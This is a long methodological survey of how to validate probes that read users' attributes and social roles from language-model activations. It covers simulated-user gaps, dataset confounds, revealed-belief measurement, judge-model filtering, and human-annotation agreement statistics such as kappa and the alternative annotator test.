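Liu and colleagues found that simulated users wrote more readable messages with fewer grammatical errors than real users, and expressed joy more often. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained polite expressions such as "please", compared with 19.9% of human turns. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. Both groups wrote a similar number of words per turn, so checking length alone would have missed these differences.

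*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compares 24 simulators with real users. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Simulators matched real users' requests fairly well but not their style of communication. The gap looked small when the researchers compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, and they attribute this to overlapping words and subjects. A simulated nurse can therefore ask about the same things as a real nurse but in a different style.

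Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, trace some of this to chatbots being trained as helpful assistants. Simulated users tend to continue until the task is done, whereas real users often give up. This difference could distort roles such as "frustrated customer".

Generated novices may be the least realistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work in which simulated pupils show a "curse of knowledge", meaning they know too much for their role. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) reports that prompting a model to answer as, say, a medical student mainly changed its style, not its reasoning. If generators write users this way, their students and doctors will differ more in tone than in what they understand, and a probe trained on them will learn the tone.

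Real conversations can have the same problem if different roles come from different datasets. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained linear probes on a model's activations to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from. They hid the chatbot's replies and deleted obvious markers, but the probes were still right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. In comparisons of two datasets, matching them on topic, purpose, follow-up behaviour and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%. A researcher who took nurses from one dataset and patients from another could therefore get about 80% accuracy from a "role probe" that had learned only to tell the datasets apart.

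### Using the controls on social roles

For the nurse and patient probe, the researcher could compute one floor from topic words, another from message length and a third from everything the user wrote. A high floor is a problem if the researcher claims to have found the subject model's own belief, but not if the aim is to predict the perceived role, since human readers also have only the text.

If a probe is tested only on conversations that the text classifier gets wrong, someone should read those conversations first. In generated data, they will include some in which the generator did not follow its instruction and wrote a nurse who sounds just like a patient. The label "nurse" is then arguably wrong, but a probe that predicts it is scored as correct.

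A transfer test needs the probe's and the text classifier's scores on the second generator, along with the score of a text classifier trained on that generator. Ideally, the last test set would come from real nurses and patients, with both groups drawn from the same source.

Fuentes and Mueller show how to move from explicit to indirect cues. They built their expertise direction from sentences that mention no profession, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They subtracted the average activation for the novice sentences from the average for the expert ones before measuring users who claimed a job. Words like "nurse" and "lawyer" could not have shaped the direction, because the sentences that defined it did not contain them.

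Jeong and colleagues keep the content constant in another way. They had a model reflect on the same dialogue once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference in activations over many dialogues. The same could be done for a nurse and a patient, but the result would show how the model plays the two roles, which may differ from how it recognises them in others.

Minimal pairs can test whether a probe distinguishes the speaker's role from the roles of other people in the message. "I'm a nurse and my sister is a patient" and "I'm a patient and my sister is a nurse" contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A probe that follows the speaker's role should give them different scores, and should still do so with other relatives, with other roles, and when the two halves of each sentence are swapped.

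## Checking a probe against people's own reports and the model's behaviour

Even if a probe predicts its labels better than a text-only baseline that uses word counts, those labels may still have come from an annotator model. To test the probe against other evidence, researchers can ask speakers what their social roles are, or look at how the subject model responds to the speakers.

These two tests can give different results for the same prediction. In the paracetamol example, if the probe labels the nurse as a patient and the subject model also responds to her as one, the prediction fails the check against her own report but passes the check against the model's behaviour.

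### What people report about themselves

Chen and colleagues had 19 people try their dashboard and compared its user model with what the participants reported about themselves. After six turns, the two matched 78% of the time across age, gender and education. The probes for these attributes had scored 94–98% on generated conversations. The two results aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy the probes lose with real users.

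The generators had instructions to make each attribute evident in the text, and Garg found that word counts alone could recover it. The participants had no such instructions, and someone who asks for a recipe may reveal nothing about their education. The labels also mean different things, since a generated conversation's label records an instruction to a model and a participant's label records that person's own answer.

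The mix of participants also affects how a probe's accuracy should be interpreted. With four age groups, two genders and three levels of education, random guessing would be right 36% of the time on average. But if 16 of the 19 participants were adults with degrees, a probe that always predicted "adult" and "college" would be right 84% of the time on age and education.

The sample is also small. Nineteen people and three attributes give at most 57 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. The 78% was measured at only one point in the conversation. Averaged over all turns, the match was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. A male default, like the one Holmov and colleagues found in three other models, could contribute to this gap, because assuming "male" when a message gives no clue is wrong only for women. With so few participants, the gap could also be due to chance.

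*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found weaker results. It used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset supplied another 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers trained linear probes on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. With one exception, the probes did better in some of the later layers than both random guessing and a baseline that always predicts the most common group. But the best macro-F1 scores were only about 0.40 with all groups included, and about 0.70 for two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 0.50.

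By contrast, the probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reached 100% accuracy on messages in which users introduce themselves, some of which state the attribute outright. Real conversations may contain less information about the attributes. When Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer the attributes from the PRISM text, it beat the majority baseline on only two of seven, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). The low probe scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the probes decode the activations badly.

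PRISM also records employment status and familiarity with language models, which are closer to social roles than age is. But in 4,898 of its conversations, participants had been told to discuss their values or a controversial topic, and about three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with a ready-made prompt. A nurse who opens with a supplied question about cafés isn't acting as a nurse. To collect stated roles, researchers would do better to ask people at the end of each conversation in what capacity they were speaking than to copy a job from a profile, since a nurse might have been speaking as a daughter.

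Researchers should also keep each person's conversations entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because PRISM participants averaged more than five conversations each, and Community Alignment participants nearly 22.

### What the replies reveal

If the question is whom the subject model assumes it is talking to, its replies are better evidence than the speaker's report. Choi and colleagues turn this into a measurement they call *revealed belief*. They continue a conversation with a request whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence if the attribute is nationality. They sample several replies, and a judge model picks the attribute value that each reply assumes, or "none of the above". The belief is the average of the judge's probabilities:

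$$p(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_n, j)$$

Here $a$ is a possible value, $y_n$ is one of $N$ replies, and $j$ is one of $m$ random orderings of the judge's answer options.

For gender in PRISM, they used two requests, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for the user's obituary. With ten replies to each request and six orderings, this takes 120 judge readings per conversation.

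Requests that reveal the model's belief about the user were hard to find, because a request can itself create that belief. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found usable requests only for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, so they had to rely on self-reports for the other PRISM attributes and for all attributes in the 70-billion-parameter model.

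When asked directly, the subject model gave the reported gender in 56% of these conversations, while the decoder gave it in 61%. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. If both decoder figures cover the same conversations, then out of every 100, the decoder was wrong about the person in 39 and wrong about the model's belief in 27. So in at least 12 of the 39, the decoder read the model's belief correctly and the model was wrong about the person.

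The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on self-reports. Choi and colleagues take this as a warning against training probes on true attributes to find out what a model believes. That seems right in principle, but the decoder and the probe differed in more than their labels. The probe read five fixed tokens from one layer, while the decoder read the user's whole last message and had its own training data.

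A belief revealed in one reply may also have little effect on others. An infobox or an obituary practically requires the model to state a gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B on requests that don't, by adding questions about topics such as welfare benefits and salaries to the real conversations. In PRISM, the average recommended salary differed between men and women by only about $100. Across all the groups they compared, the largest significant difference was $882.70, while recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

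These group differences understate the effect of the model's belief, because the researchers grouped people by what they had reported. Suppose a model recommends $d$ dollars more when it assumes a man, and assumes the right gender for a share $t$ of the men and the same share of the women. Men then gain $td$ on average and women gain $(1-t)d$, so the reported groups differ by

$$td - (1-t)d = (2t-1)\,d$$

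With $t = 0.6$, the visible difference is a fifth of the real effect, so a gap of $100 would come from an effect of $500. Grouping the conversations by revealed belief would avoid this dilution. But even $500 is small compared with $20,000, so something else must account for most of the variation.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic predicted the advice best. For example, whether the earlier conversation was about job searching or travel mattered more to the recommended salary than the user's age or gender. The same could happen with roles. A subject model might give fewer warnings after any conversation about doses. If nurses ask about doses more than patients do, the model will seem to treat nurses differently, even without inferring anything about them. Researchers should therefore compare nurses with patients who asked about the same topic.

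### Judge models and filters

Revealed belief starts from the subject model's own replies, but a second model still interprets them, which in Choi and colleagues' study was GPT-4.1-mini. This is a fairly small worry for gender, since obituaries are full of pronouns, but it would be a larger one for roles. It is debatable whether a paragraph about liver tests is written for a nurse or a well-read patient, and a judge model might decide by the same stereotype that misled the annotator. The option "none of the above" helps only if the judge uses it.

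As the judge, GPT-4.1-mini also determined which examples the decoder learned from. Each training example paired a system prompt that revealed something about the user with a question whose answer should depend on it. GPT-4.1-mini kept an example only if it inferred the intended attribute from the replies and gave that attribute a probability at least 0.01 higher than when the system prompt was empty. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then checked the remaining examples and caught some of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes.

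| | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples before filtering | 399,232 | 421,632 |
| Left after GPT-4.1-mini's filter | 78,964 (20%) | 109,514 (26%) |
| Distinct examples left after the second check | 66,697 (17%) | 95,166 (23%) |

Discarding four fifths of the data is defensible in training, because decoders trained without the filters read attributes about as well or worse, and their performance often declined as training went on. But Choi and colleagues filtered most of their test data too, so the scores mainly describe cases in which the subject model showed a belief that GPT-4.1-mini could detect. If GPT-4.1-mini consistently mislabels some kinds of reply, the decoder can learn those errors in training, and the test can then count them as correct.

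The PRISM filter was less strict. It kept a conversation if the infobox and the obituary pointed to the same gender, even if that gender was wrong. This still selects the easier cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 conversations pass and the decoder matches the model's belief in 438 of them (73%). In the other 400, the model has shown no stable belief for the decoder to match, but a dashboard would still display a gender for those users.

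Passing the filter also doesn't prove that the model held a belief. If it held none, and its answer to each request leaned towards "male" or "female" at random, the two answers would still agree about half the time. They would agree more often if the model had the same default for both requests. The training filter guards against defaults by comparing each belief with an empty prompt, but the PRISM filter does not. A researcher who adapts this method for roles should report how many conversations pass, and how often the two answers agree when no conversation precedes the requests.

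Using GPT-4 as the judge also limits what Chen and colleagues' steering test can prove. The probes trained for steering had a success rate of 93–100%, which means that GPT-4 made 28 to 30 correct matches on the 30 questions for each attribute. Guessing between two replies would give about 15. With so few questions, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 89%, but steering clearly changed the replies in ways that GPT-4 could recognise.

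If GPT-4 was recognising a stereotype it shares with the generators, the test shows that the probe's direction affects replies, but it doesn't show that the chatbot applies the stereotype to a real user whose messages contain no stereotyped cues.

Steering can still expose a probe that is accurate but relies on features that have little effect on the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that read all layers of the subject model with one that read only a middle layer. Neither was clearly better at reading attributes. They then adjusted the activations until each decoder's output changed to a different attribute, and checked whether the subject model's replies changed too. The replies often changed with the all-layer decoder, but much less with the middle-layer one. Transluce, the non-profit that published the study, has released both kinds of decoder, so other researchers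 can repeat the comparison.

### Scoring behaviour without a judge

A judge is needed only when the subject model answers in free text. If the possible answers are fixed in advance, a researcher can read the subject model's probability for each one directly.

Holmov and colleagues ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. They use four question templates and rotate the options so that each appears under every letter, because models can favour certain letters. They then average the letter probabilities. They count steering as successful if it changes the model's answers to the target value.

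Control experiments are easy to run when no judge is needed. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the compressed user representation that Holmov and colleagues trained changed 78% of the answers to the target, compared with 21% for ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction. But steering with the compressed representation also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. In Qwen3-8B, even random directions changed 27%. A success rate reported without these controls would be hard to interpret.

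To test steering on gender, Choi and colleagues instead wrote the start of the model's reply, such as a statement that it would base its response on the user's gender, ending in "which is", and measured the probability of each possible next word. The same method can check a probe against a separate intervention. They found small sets of neurons, 8 to 26 per country, that influenced whether the model took a user to be from France, India or South Korea. As they strengthened a country's neurons, both the model's answers and the decoder's moved towards that country, though the decoder had not been trained on interventions of this kind.

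Both methods name the attribute, so they may prompt an inference the model would not otherwise make. They can also fail because a model is reluctant to guess. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 70B about the gender of PRISM users, its answers matched the users' self-reports only 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice, while the decoder's answers matched 47% of the time. None of these results is impressive, since always naming the most common gender in PRISM is right about half the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that models encode a user's age but are poor at acknowledging it or acting on it.

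Neplenbroek and colleagues' yes-or-no and salary questions don't name the attribute and need no judge. However, the researchers recorded only the answer, which can hide small effects. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the answer is still "yes".

### A test for experts and novices

Suppose a researcher has a probe that separates expert from novice Python programmers, and wants to know whether the subject model treats the two differently. The researcher writes 20 follow-up questions, each with two possible answers, one better for an expert and one better for a novice. One might be, "I have a free evening. Should I read an introduction to loops or a guide to how Python manages memory?" None of the questions mentions experience. Several programming teachers mark which answer suits experts and which suits novices, and the researcher keeps only the questions they agree on. This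 takes far less work than labelling thousands of conversations, and the answer key doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

The researcher adds question $k$ to a conversation $x$, asks for a single letter, and computes

$$\ell_k(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{letter of the expert answer})}{P(\text{letter of the novice answer})}$$

once with the expert answer as B and once with it as A. An invented example shows why both orders are necessary:

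| Expert answer is | Probability of A | Probability of B | $\ell_k(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | +1.25 |

The model chooses A both times, so counting its answers would show only a bias towards A. If that bias adds a constant $c$ to the log-odds of whichever answer is A, it lowers the first figure by $c$ and raises the second by $c$, so averaging the two cancels it. Here the average is 0.28, which favours "expert".

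The model will favour one answer to some questions whoever is asking. The researcher therefore repeats the measurement after a neutral greeting instead of the conversation and subtracts the result. If the greeting gives −0.50, the score for this question is 0.78, so the conversation has multiplied the odds of the expert answer by about 2.2. The conversation's behavioural score is the average over the 20 questions. The researcher should also report how much the scores vary between questions, because an average can hide the lack of a stable belief.

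The probe's output should rise with the behavioural score among conversations on the same topic. If the topics differed, a conversation about memory could favour the guide to memory because the subject had come up. Holding out the topic of each follow-up question helps for the same reason.

Choosing letters is an artificial task, and a model might pick the expert's book but then write a beginner's explanation. To test this without a judge, the researcher could ask a teacher to write two replies to the same question, one that defines its terms and one that assumes the reader knows them. The researcher then measures how much the conversation changes the relative probability the subject model assigns to the two replies, compared with the neutral greeting. Longer replies usually get lower probabilities, but the same two replies appear in both measurements, so the effect of length cancels.

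A correlation between the probe's output and the subject model's answers still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe measures, because both depend on the user's words. The researcher should also steer the model along the probe's direction while keeping the conversation fixed. If the model uses that direction, the behavioural score should change more than it does when steering by the same amount along random directions, and answers to questions unrelated to expertise, such as which of two cities is further north, should stay the same. If the probe matches the programmers' own accounts of their experience but steering leaves the 20 answers unchanged, the probe probably measures something about the users that the model doesn't use for these questions.

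## Comparing model-made labels with human judgments

Tests of the subject model's behaviour don't show whether the annotator model labelled the speakers correctly in the first place. To find that out, researchers need people to label some of the same conversations. A *human reference sample* is a random sample of conversations whose labels come from people who have not seen the model's labels. An audit with such a sample has four steps:

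1. Write a codebook, a document that defines each role and settles the hard cases in advance, with "unclear" as one of the options.
2. Draw conversations at random, and add extra ones from the rare roles.
3. Have at least three people label every conversation, each working alone.
4. Compare their labels with the annotator's for each role and each group of speakers.

With only two readers, a disagreement leaves no majority. At two minutes per conversation, three readers would need 30 hours in total to label 300 conversations.

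### Readers or speakers

Human readers' judgments are enough to support a claim about how people would read a message, but researchers who claim that a model recognises nurses need the speakers' own answers about their occupation, or records of it.

Speakers should choose from the roles in the codebook before a dashboard shows them what the chatbot has inferred. Their answers can still be wrong, since someone who falsely told the chatbot she was a doctor to get a franker reply may tell the researcher the same thing.

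Where possible, researchers should collect both participants' stated roles and readers' judgments for the same conversations. Suppose 200 nurses and patients state their roles, and readers identify 150 correctly, call 40 unclear and get 10 wrong. If an annotator model matches the stated role in 190 cases, it may be using real cues that people overlook, or it may be relying on a giveaway, such as a greeting that only the hospital's own software inserts. Without the readers' labels, researchers would have little reason to look for such a giveaway.

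Researchers who use old public logs can't ask the speakers, so their audit, like one of generated conversations, can cover only the perceived role.

### Writing the codebook

People given loose instructions make different decisions about what the instructions leave open. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Duolingo, which tags short sentences by who might say them, so that the characters in its language app say things that fit their age, gender and diet. Its annotators had tagged about 195,000 texts under broad guidelines. The researchers then wrote detailed rules, and one trained person per language relabelled a sample of about 3,000 texts in eleven languages.

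For the tag "male", kappa between the old and new labels was 1.00 in Italian and 0.91 in Japanese, but only 0.03 in English and 0.07 in Chinese. Annotators had inferred gender in different ways, for instance from the gender of the speaker's partner. Under the new rules, "My wife is smart" shows only that the speaker is an adult.

A codebook for social roles needs similar rules for phrases like "my patient" and "I used to be a nurse", and for text the speaker has pasted from elsewhere. The most important rule is about vocabulary. If the rule is that "qds" identifies a doctor, three readers will label the nurse a doctor, as the annotator model did, and their agreement will hide the mistake.

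Human labels can also be influenced by a model that helped write the codebook. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to help find patterns in sample sentences, and language experts then reviewed the patterns and combined them into rules. This is a sensible way to make a company's tags consistent, but in an audit it could bring the model's concept of a nurse into the human labels.

The annotator model should receive the same rules as the human readers. When Gao and colleagues removed the detailed rules from GPT-4.1's prompt, its F1 for "meat-eater" fell from 0.86 to 0.52. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and most of its positive labels are right.) However, DeepSeek V3 identified parents slightly better without the rules.

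Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) show that a missing label option can lower agreement between human annotators. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether chatbots had completed their users' tasks in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Without seeing the model's labels, the two researchers then labelled a sample as "completed", "partially completed" or "not completed". They agreed with each other on 62% of the 254 conversations they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.25. In 51 of the 97 disagreements, one chose "completed" and the other "not completed", mostly because the user had no concrete task and had, for example, written only "Hi". If a "no task" option had settled all 51, they would have agreed on 82%.

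A user who writes only "Hi" has shown no social role. The codebook should distinguish messages like this from those with signs of several roles. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), people rated how competent a social media post makes its target seem, from −3 to +3. A score of 0 could mean neutral, not applicable or no information, so nobody can tell which one a rater meant.

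### Drawing the sample

A random sample gives good estimates for common roles but poor ones for rare roles. If a tenth of the speakers are experts, 300 random conversations will include about 30 experts. If the annotator finds 9 of them, the share of all experts it finds could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

Extra conversations with experts are hard to collect because researchers don't yet know which conversations involve experts. If they sample only those the model has labelled "expert", they leave out every expert the model missed. They can then measure how often the label is right, but not what share of experts receive it. To avoid this, they can look for other signs of expertise, such as job titles in profiles or survey answers. They should also record each conversation's chance of selection so that they can weight the results later.

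Some researchers choose conversations on which a model disagrees with existing labels, which helps repair a dataset but gives a poor estimate of accuracy. Gao and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find such texts, and sampled about two disagreements for every agreement. On the relabelled texts, the best of four models reached an F1 of only 0.44 for "child". On a wider test set, in which texts outside the sample kept their old labels, F1 for "child" exceeded 0.7. The final comparison also included Claude, and Gao and colleagues warn that its scores should be interpreted with caution because they had used its disagreements to select the texts.

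### Kappa and the missing experts

Suppose readers have labelled 100 speakers as customers or experts, and the researcher compares their majority labels with the annotator's:

| | Annotator: customer | Annotator: expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: customer | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People: expert | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The annotator agrees with people on 91 of the 100 speakers, only one more than it would if it labeled every speaker a customer.

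*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_r p_r\, q_r$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_r$ is the share of speakers to whom people give role $r$, and $q_r$ is the share to whom the annotator gives it. If the annotator handed out its 95 "customer" and 5 "expert" labels at random, it would agree with people on

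$$p_e = 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

of the speakers. Kappa is therefore $(0.91 - 0.86)/(1 - 0.86)$, or about 0.36. The annotator that calls everybody a customer gets 0.

Kappa still doesn't show which roles the annotator mislabels. The researcher can see this in the rows and columns of the table. The annotator finds 3 of the 10 experts (a *recall* of 30%), and 3 of its 5 "expert" labels are right (a *precision* of 60%). With only ten experts, the true recall could be from about 11% to 60%, so the sample needs extra experts.

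Both agreement and kappa depend on how common the roles are. If the same annotator labelled 50 customers and 50 experts with the same error rates, its agreement would fall from 91% to 64% and its kappa to 0.28. A figure from a sample with extra experts therefore does not apply directly to the whole dataset.

Hicke and Tomlinson faced this problem because their sample contained 100 conversations with each of GPT-4o-mini's three labels, although "completed" was far more common than the others in the full data. On this sample, the model's labels matched one author's on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and the other's on 39% (kappa 0.12). To estimate agreement on all the conversations, they weighted each label by its frequency in the full data, and agreement rose to 72% and 81%, respectively.

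The rise occurs because the second person agreed with GPT-4o-mini 95% of the time when it chose "completed", and the published figures imply that it gave this label to a little over 80% of conversations. Kappa hardly increases. Applying the same weights to the published counts gives about 0.30 for the first person and 0.18 for the second. Labelling every conversation "completed" would have matched the second person about 92% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's labels. Hicke and Tomlinson interpret the labels cautiously, as a sign of how concrete the user's task was.

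Low error rates can also come from easy cases. Liu and colleagues found an error rate of under 5% for GPT-5-mini's labels of personal information, with 21 errors in 540 labels, six for each of 90 conversations. But for many of those labels, the correct answer may have been that the user revealed nothing. If only 100 of the 540 labels involved information the user had revealed, and all the errors were among them, the error rate for those labels would be 21%. The errors could also affect as many as 21 of the 90 conversations. A study of social roles should therefore report errors separately for speakers who show a role and for those who show none.

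### Comparing roles, groups and kinds of text

An average score across roles can hide an annotator's poor performance on one of them. On Gao and colleagues' relabelled texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.93 for "female" and 0.89 for "elderly", but only 0.44 for "child". The four models still agreed with one another moderately well on "child" (a multi-rater kappa of 0.60).

Averages over groups of speakers also need to be broken down. In the part of the data that Duolingo has released, GPT-4.1's F1 for "adult" is 0.86 overall, but 0.90 in English and 0.72 in Italian. For "vegetarian", F1 is lowest in English among the five languages, at 0.69, compared with 0.90 in Spanish. There are only 91 "vegetarian" sentences in total, so the figures for single languages are rough.

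For social roles, the groups might be native and non-native writers. If an annotator identified 80% of the native experts and 50% of the non-native ones, and four fifths of the experts were native writers, its overall recall would be 74%. A probe trained on its labels could learn to treat fluent English as a sign of expertise. Writers should report their own group, since an annotator's guess could bring in the same stereotype.

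Annotators may also read generated text differently from human-written text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Citing Less Critically*, a study of how language models cite research. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each citation supported, contrasted with or merely mentioned earlier work. Three people labelled 90 sentences by human authors without seeing Gemini's labels, and also labelled the sentences that GPT-5.1 had written to replace them.

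The judge's kappa with the human majority was 0.60 on the human sentences and 0.51 on GPT-5.1's. With 90 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the judge may be equally good at both or noticeably worse at one. The human labels still confirmed the study's main finding. By majority vote, people labelled 37% of the human sentences and 55% of GPT-5.1's as supporting, so the difference was not produced by the judge.

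Liu and colleagues could have done a similar check, since 30 of their 90 conversations were real and 60 were simulated, but they reported the errors for all 90 together. If all 21 errors had been in the real conversations, the error rate there would have been 12%. A probe study that trains on generated conversations and tests on real ones should report the annotator's accuracy on each kind.

### The alternative annotator test

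No fixed value of kappa shows that an annotator is good enough, because people themselves agree more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose to compare the model with individual people instead. Their test shows whether a model may replace a human annotator, and needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. For role labels, it works as follows:

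1. Leave out one reader, $j$.
2. For each speaker, compute the share of the remaining readers who chose the same role as reader $j$, and the share who chose the same role as the annotator model.
3. Let $\rho_j^{f}$ be the proportion of speakers on whom the model scores at least as high as reader $j$, and $\rho_j^{h}$ the proportion on whom reader $j$ scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
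4. Test statistically whether $\rho_j^{f} > \rho_j^{h} - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every reader, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the readers.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the readers are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger where replacing people saves more money. They tested six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace people in some cases but not others.

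The test treats all speakers alike, which is a problem when a role is rare. Suppose three readers agree on all 100 speakers in the customer and expert example. Each reader has $\rho_j^{h} = 1$, and the annotator has $\rho_j^{f} = 0.91$. With a margin of 0.2, the annotator's score must be clearly above 0.80. The sampling error is only about 0.03, so the annotator passes despite missing seven of the ten experts. Even an annotator that calls everybody a customer would pass, with a score of 0.90. Both annotators would fail with a margin of 0.1. Researchers should run the test separately on customers and experts, with enough extra experts to make the result for experts meaningful.

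Passing also means only that the model labels the text about as well as a person does. If all the human readers mistake the nurse for a family carer, a model that makes the same mistake will pass.

### Choosing an annotator with the same sample

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) needed an annotator for almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers work with coding agents. One of their labels sorts users into "expert nitpicker", "vague requester", "mind changer" and "other". These are styles of behaviour, but the procedure would also suit social roles. Two people refined the codebook on ten sessions until they agreed on every label. They then labelled 90 more independently and discussed each disagreement until they had 100 agreed labels.

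Before the discussion, the two people had agreed on 71 of the 90 sessions (79%, kappa 0.66). The best models matched 69% of the labels agreed after discussion, and the worst matched 46%. The gap between people and models is probably wider than the ten points between 79% and 69%. If the discussion left the 71 matching labels unchanged and settled each of the other 19 by choosing one person's label, the two people matched the agreed labels 89% of the time on average. This comparison somewhat favours the people, since they decided the agreed labels.

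Baumann and colleagues used the same 100 sessions to choose among about ten models, with two to four prompts each, and to report the accuracy of the best one. Chance usually inflates the top score in such a comparison. If ten models were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 72% on average on 100 sessions. Errors that the models share would reduce this effect but not remove it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the model and prompt on one half of the sample and reporting their accuracy on the other.

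### When people disagree

One objection to the procedure is that people may have no settled view for a model to match. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found little agreement among human raters. They generated 2,000 dialogues in which a user seeks advice about a career or investments. Four crowd workers rated each dialogue in a sample of 100 on qualities such as how natural it was and whether the personal details fitted the user's profile. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from −0.15 to 0.22.

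GPT-4.1 rated the full set, and its average scores were nearly perfect on three of the five criteria. For the accuracy of personal details in the investment dialogues, it averaged 4.98 out of 5, while the workers averaged 3.52. The workers' averages were all above the middle of the scale, so they broadly accepted the dialogues, but their ratings can't show whether GPT-4.1 was right about any particular dialogue. The workers also rated quality rather than roles, so readers may not disagree as much about who is a nurse.

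Low agreement can come from careless readers, vague instructions, items that are too alike to tell apart, or real differences of opinion. A researcher can narrow down the cause by giving the same readers some of the same conversations again a few weeks later. Readers who contradict themselves are probably careless or confused by the codebook. If each reader is consistent but they still differ from one another, they probably hold different opinions.

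Even readers who often disagree can give useful information as a group. Ayesh and colleagues had four to seven people rate each post, then repeatedly split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average scores:

| Quality rated | Alpha between raters | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Sociability | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Competence | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Averaging cancels some of the individual variation. Raters agreed least on competence, the quality closest to the distinction between experts and novices. However, they judged how a post portrays someone else, such as a politician, not how competent its writer is.

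Instead of forcing a single label on each conversation, researchers can keep the whole distribution of readers' answers. Suppose ten people read the paracetamol message, and six choose "family carer", three choose "nurse" and one chooses "unclear". If $p_r$ is now the share of readers who chose role $r$ for this message, and $q_r$ is the annotator's probability for that role, the distance between them is

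$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r |p_r - q_r|$$

An annotator that gives "family carer" a probability of 1 has a distance of 0.4, although a majority vote would count it as right. One that gives 0.5 to "family carer", 0.4 to "nurse" and 0.1 to "unclear" has a distance of 0.1. One that is certain of "doctor" has the maximum distance of 1. A probe can also learn from such distributions, because the formula for training a logistic regression works when $y_i$ is a fraction such as 0.6.

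Three readers are too few to show whether a message is ambiguous. If 60% of all readers would choose "family carer" and the rest "nurse", three random readers would agree unanimously 28% of the time, and the message would look clear. Researchers could have three people label the whole sample and ten or more label a random part of it. If the answers for some role are still spread almost evenly, the text doesn't determine which role readers perceive, and a probe's high score on that role needs another explanation.

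Showing readers the model's label and letting them correct it saves time, but people tend to stay close to a suggestion, an effect called *anchoring*. Suppose readers working alone would agree with the model on 70 of 100 conversations. If they accept its label in half of the other 30, agreement rises to 85% although the model is no better. Anchoring is probably strongest where readers are least sure, so it would hide the disagreement that the audit should measure. Gao and colleagues revealed the model's output only after their annotators had made a first judgment.

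People can also anchor one another. When Baumann and colleagues labelled the code repositories in their data, the second person reviewed the first person's labels and either kept or changed them. This may produce good labels, but it doesn't measure how much the two would have agreed if they had worked independently.

Researchers also need care when they go back over disagreements between people and the model. Such reviews are useful because people overlook things. Duolingo's original annotators, who worked through batches of over 10,000 texts, were seldom wrong when they applied a tag but often found only about half of the texts that should have had it. (This figure comes from the sample with extra disagreements, so it probably overstates how much they missed.)

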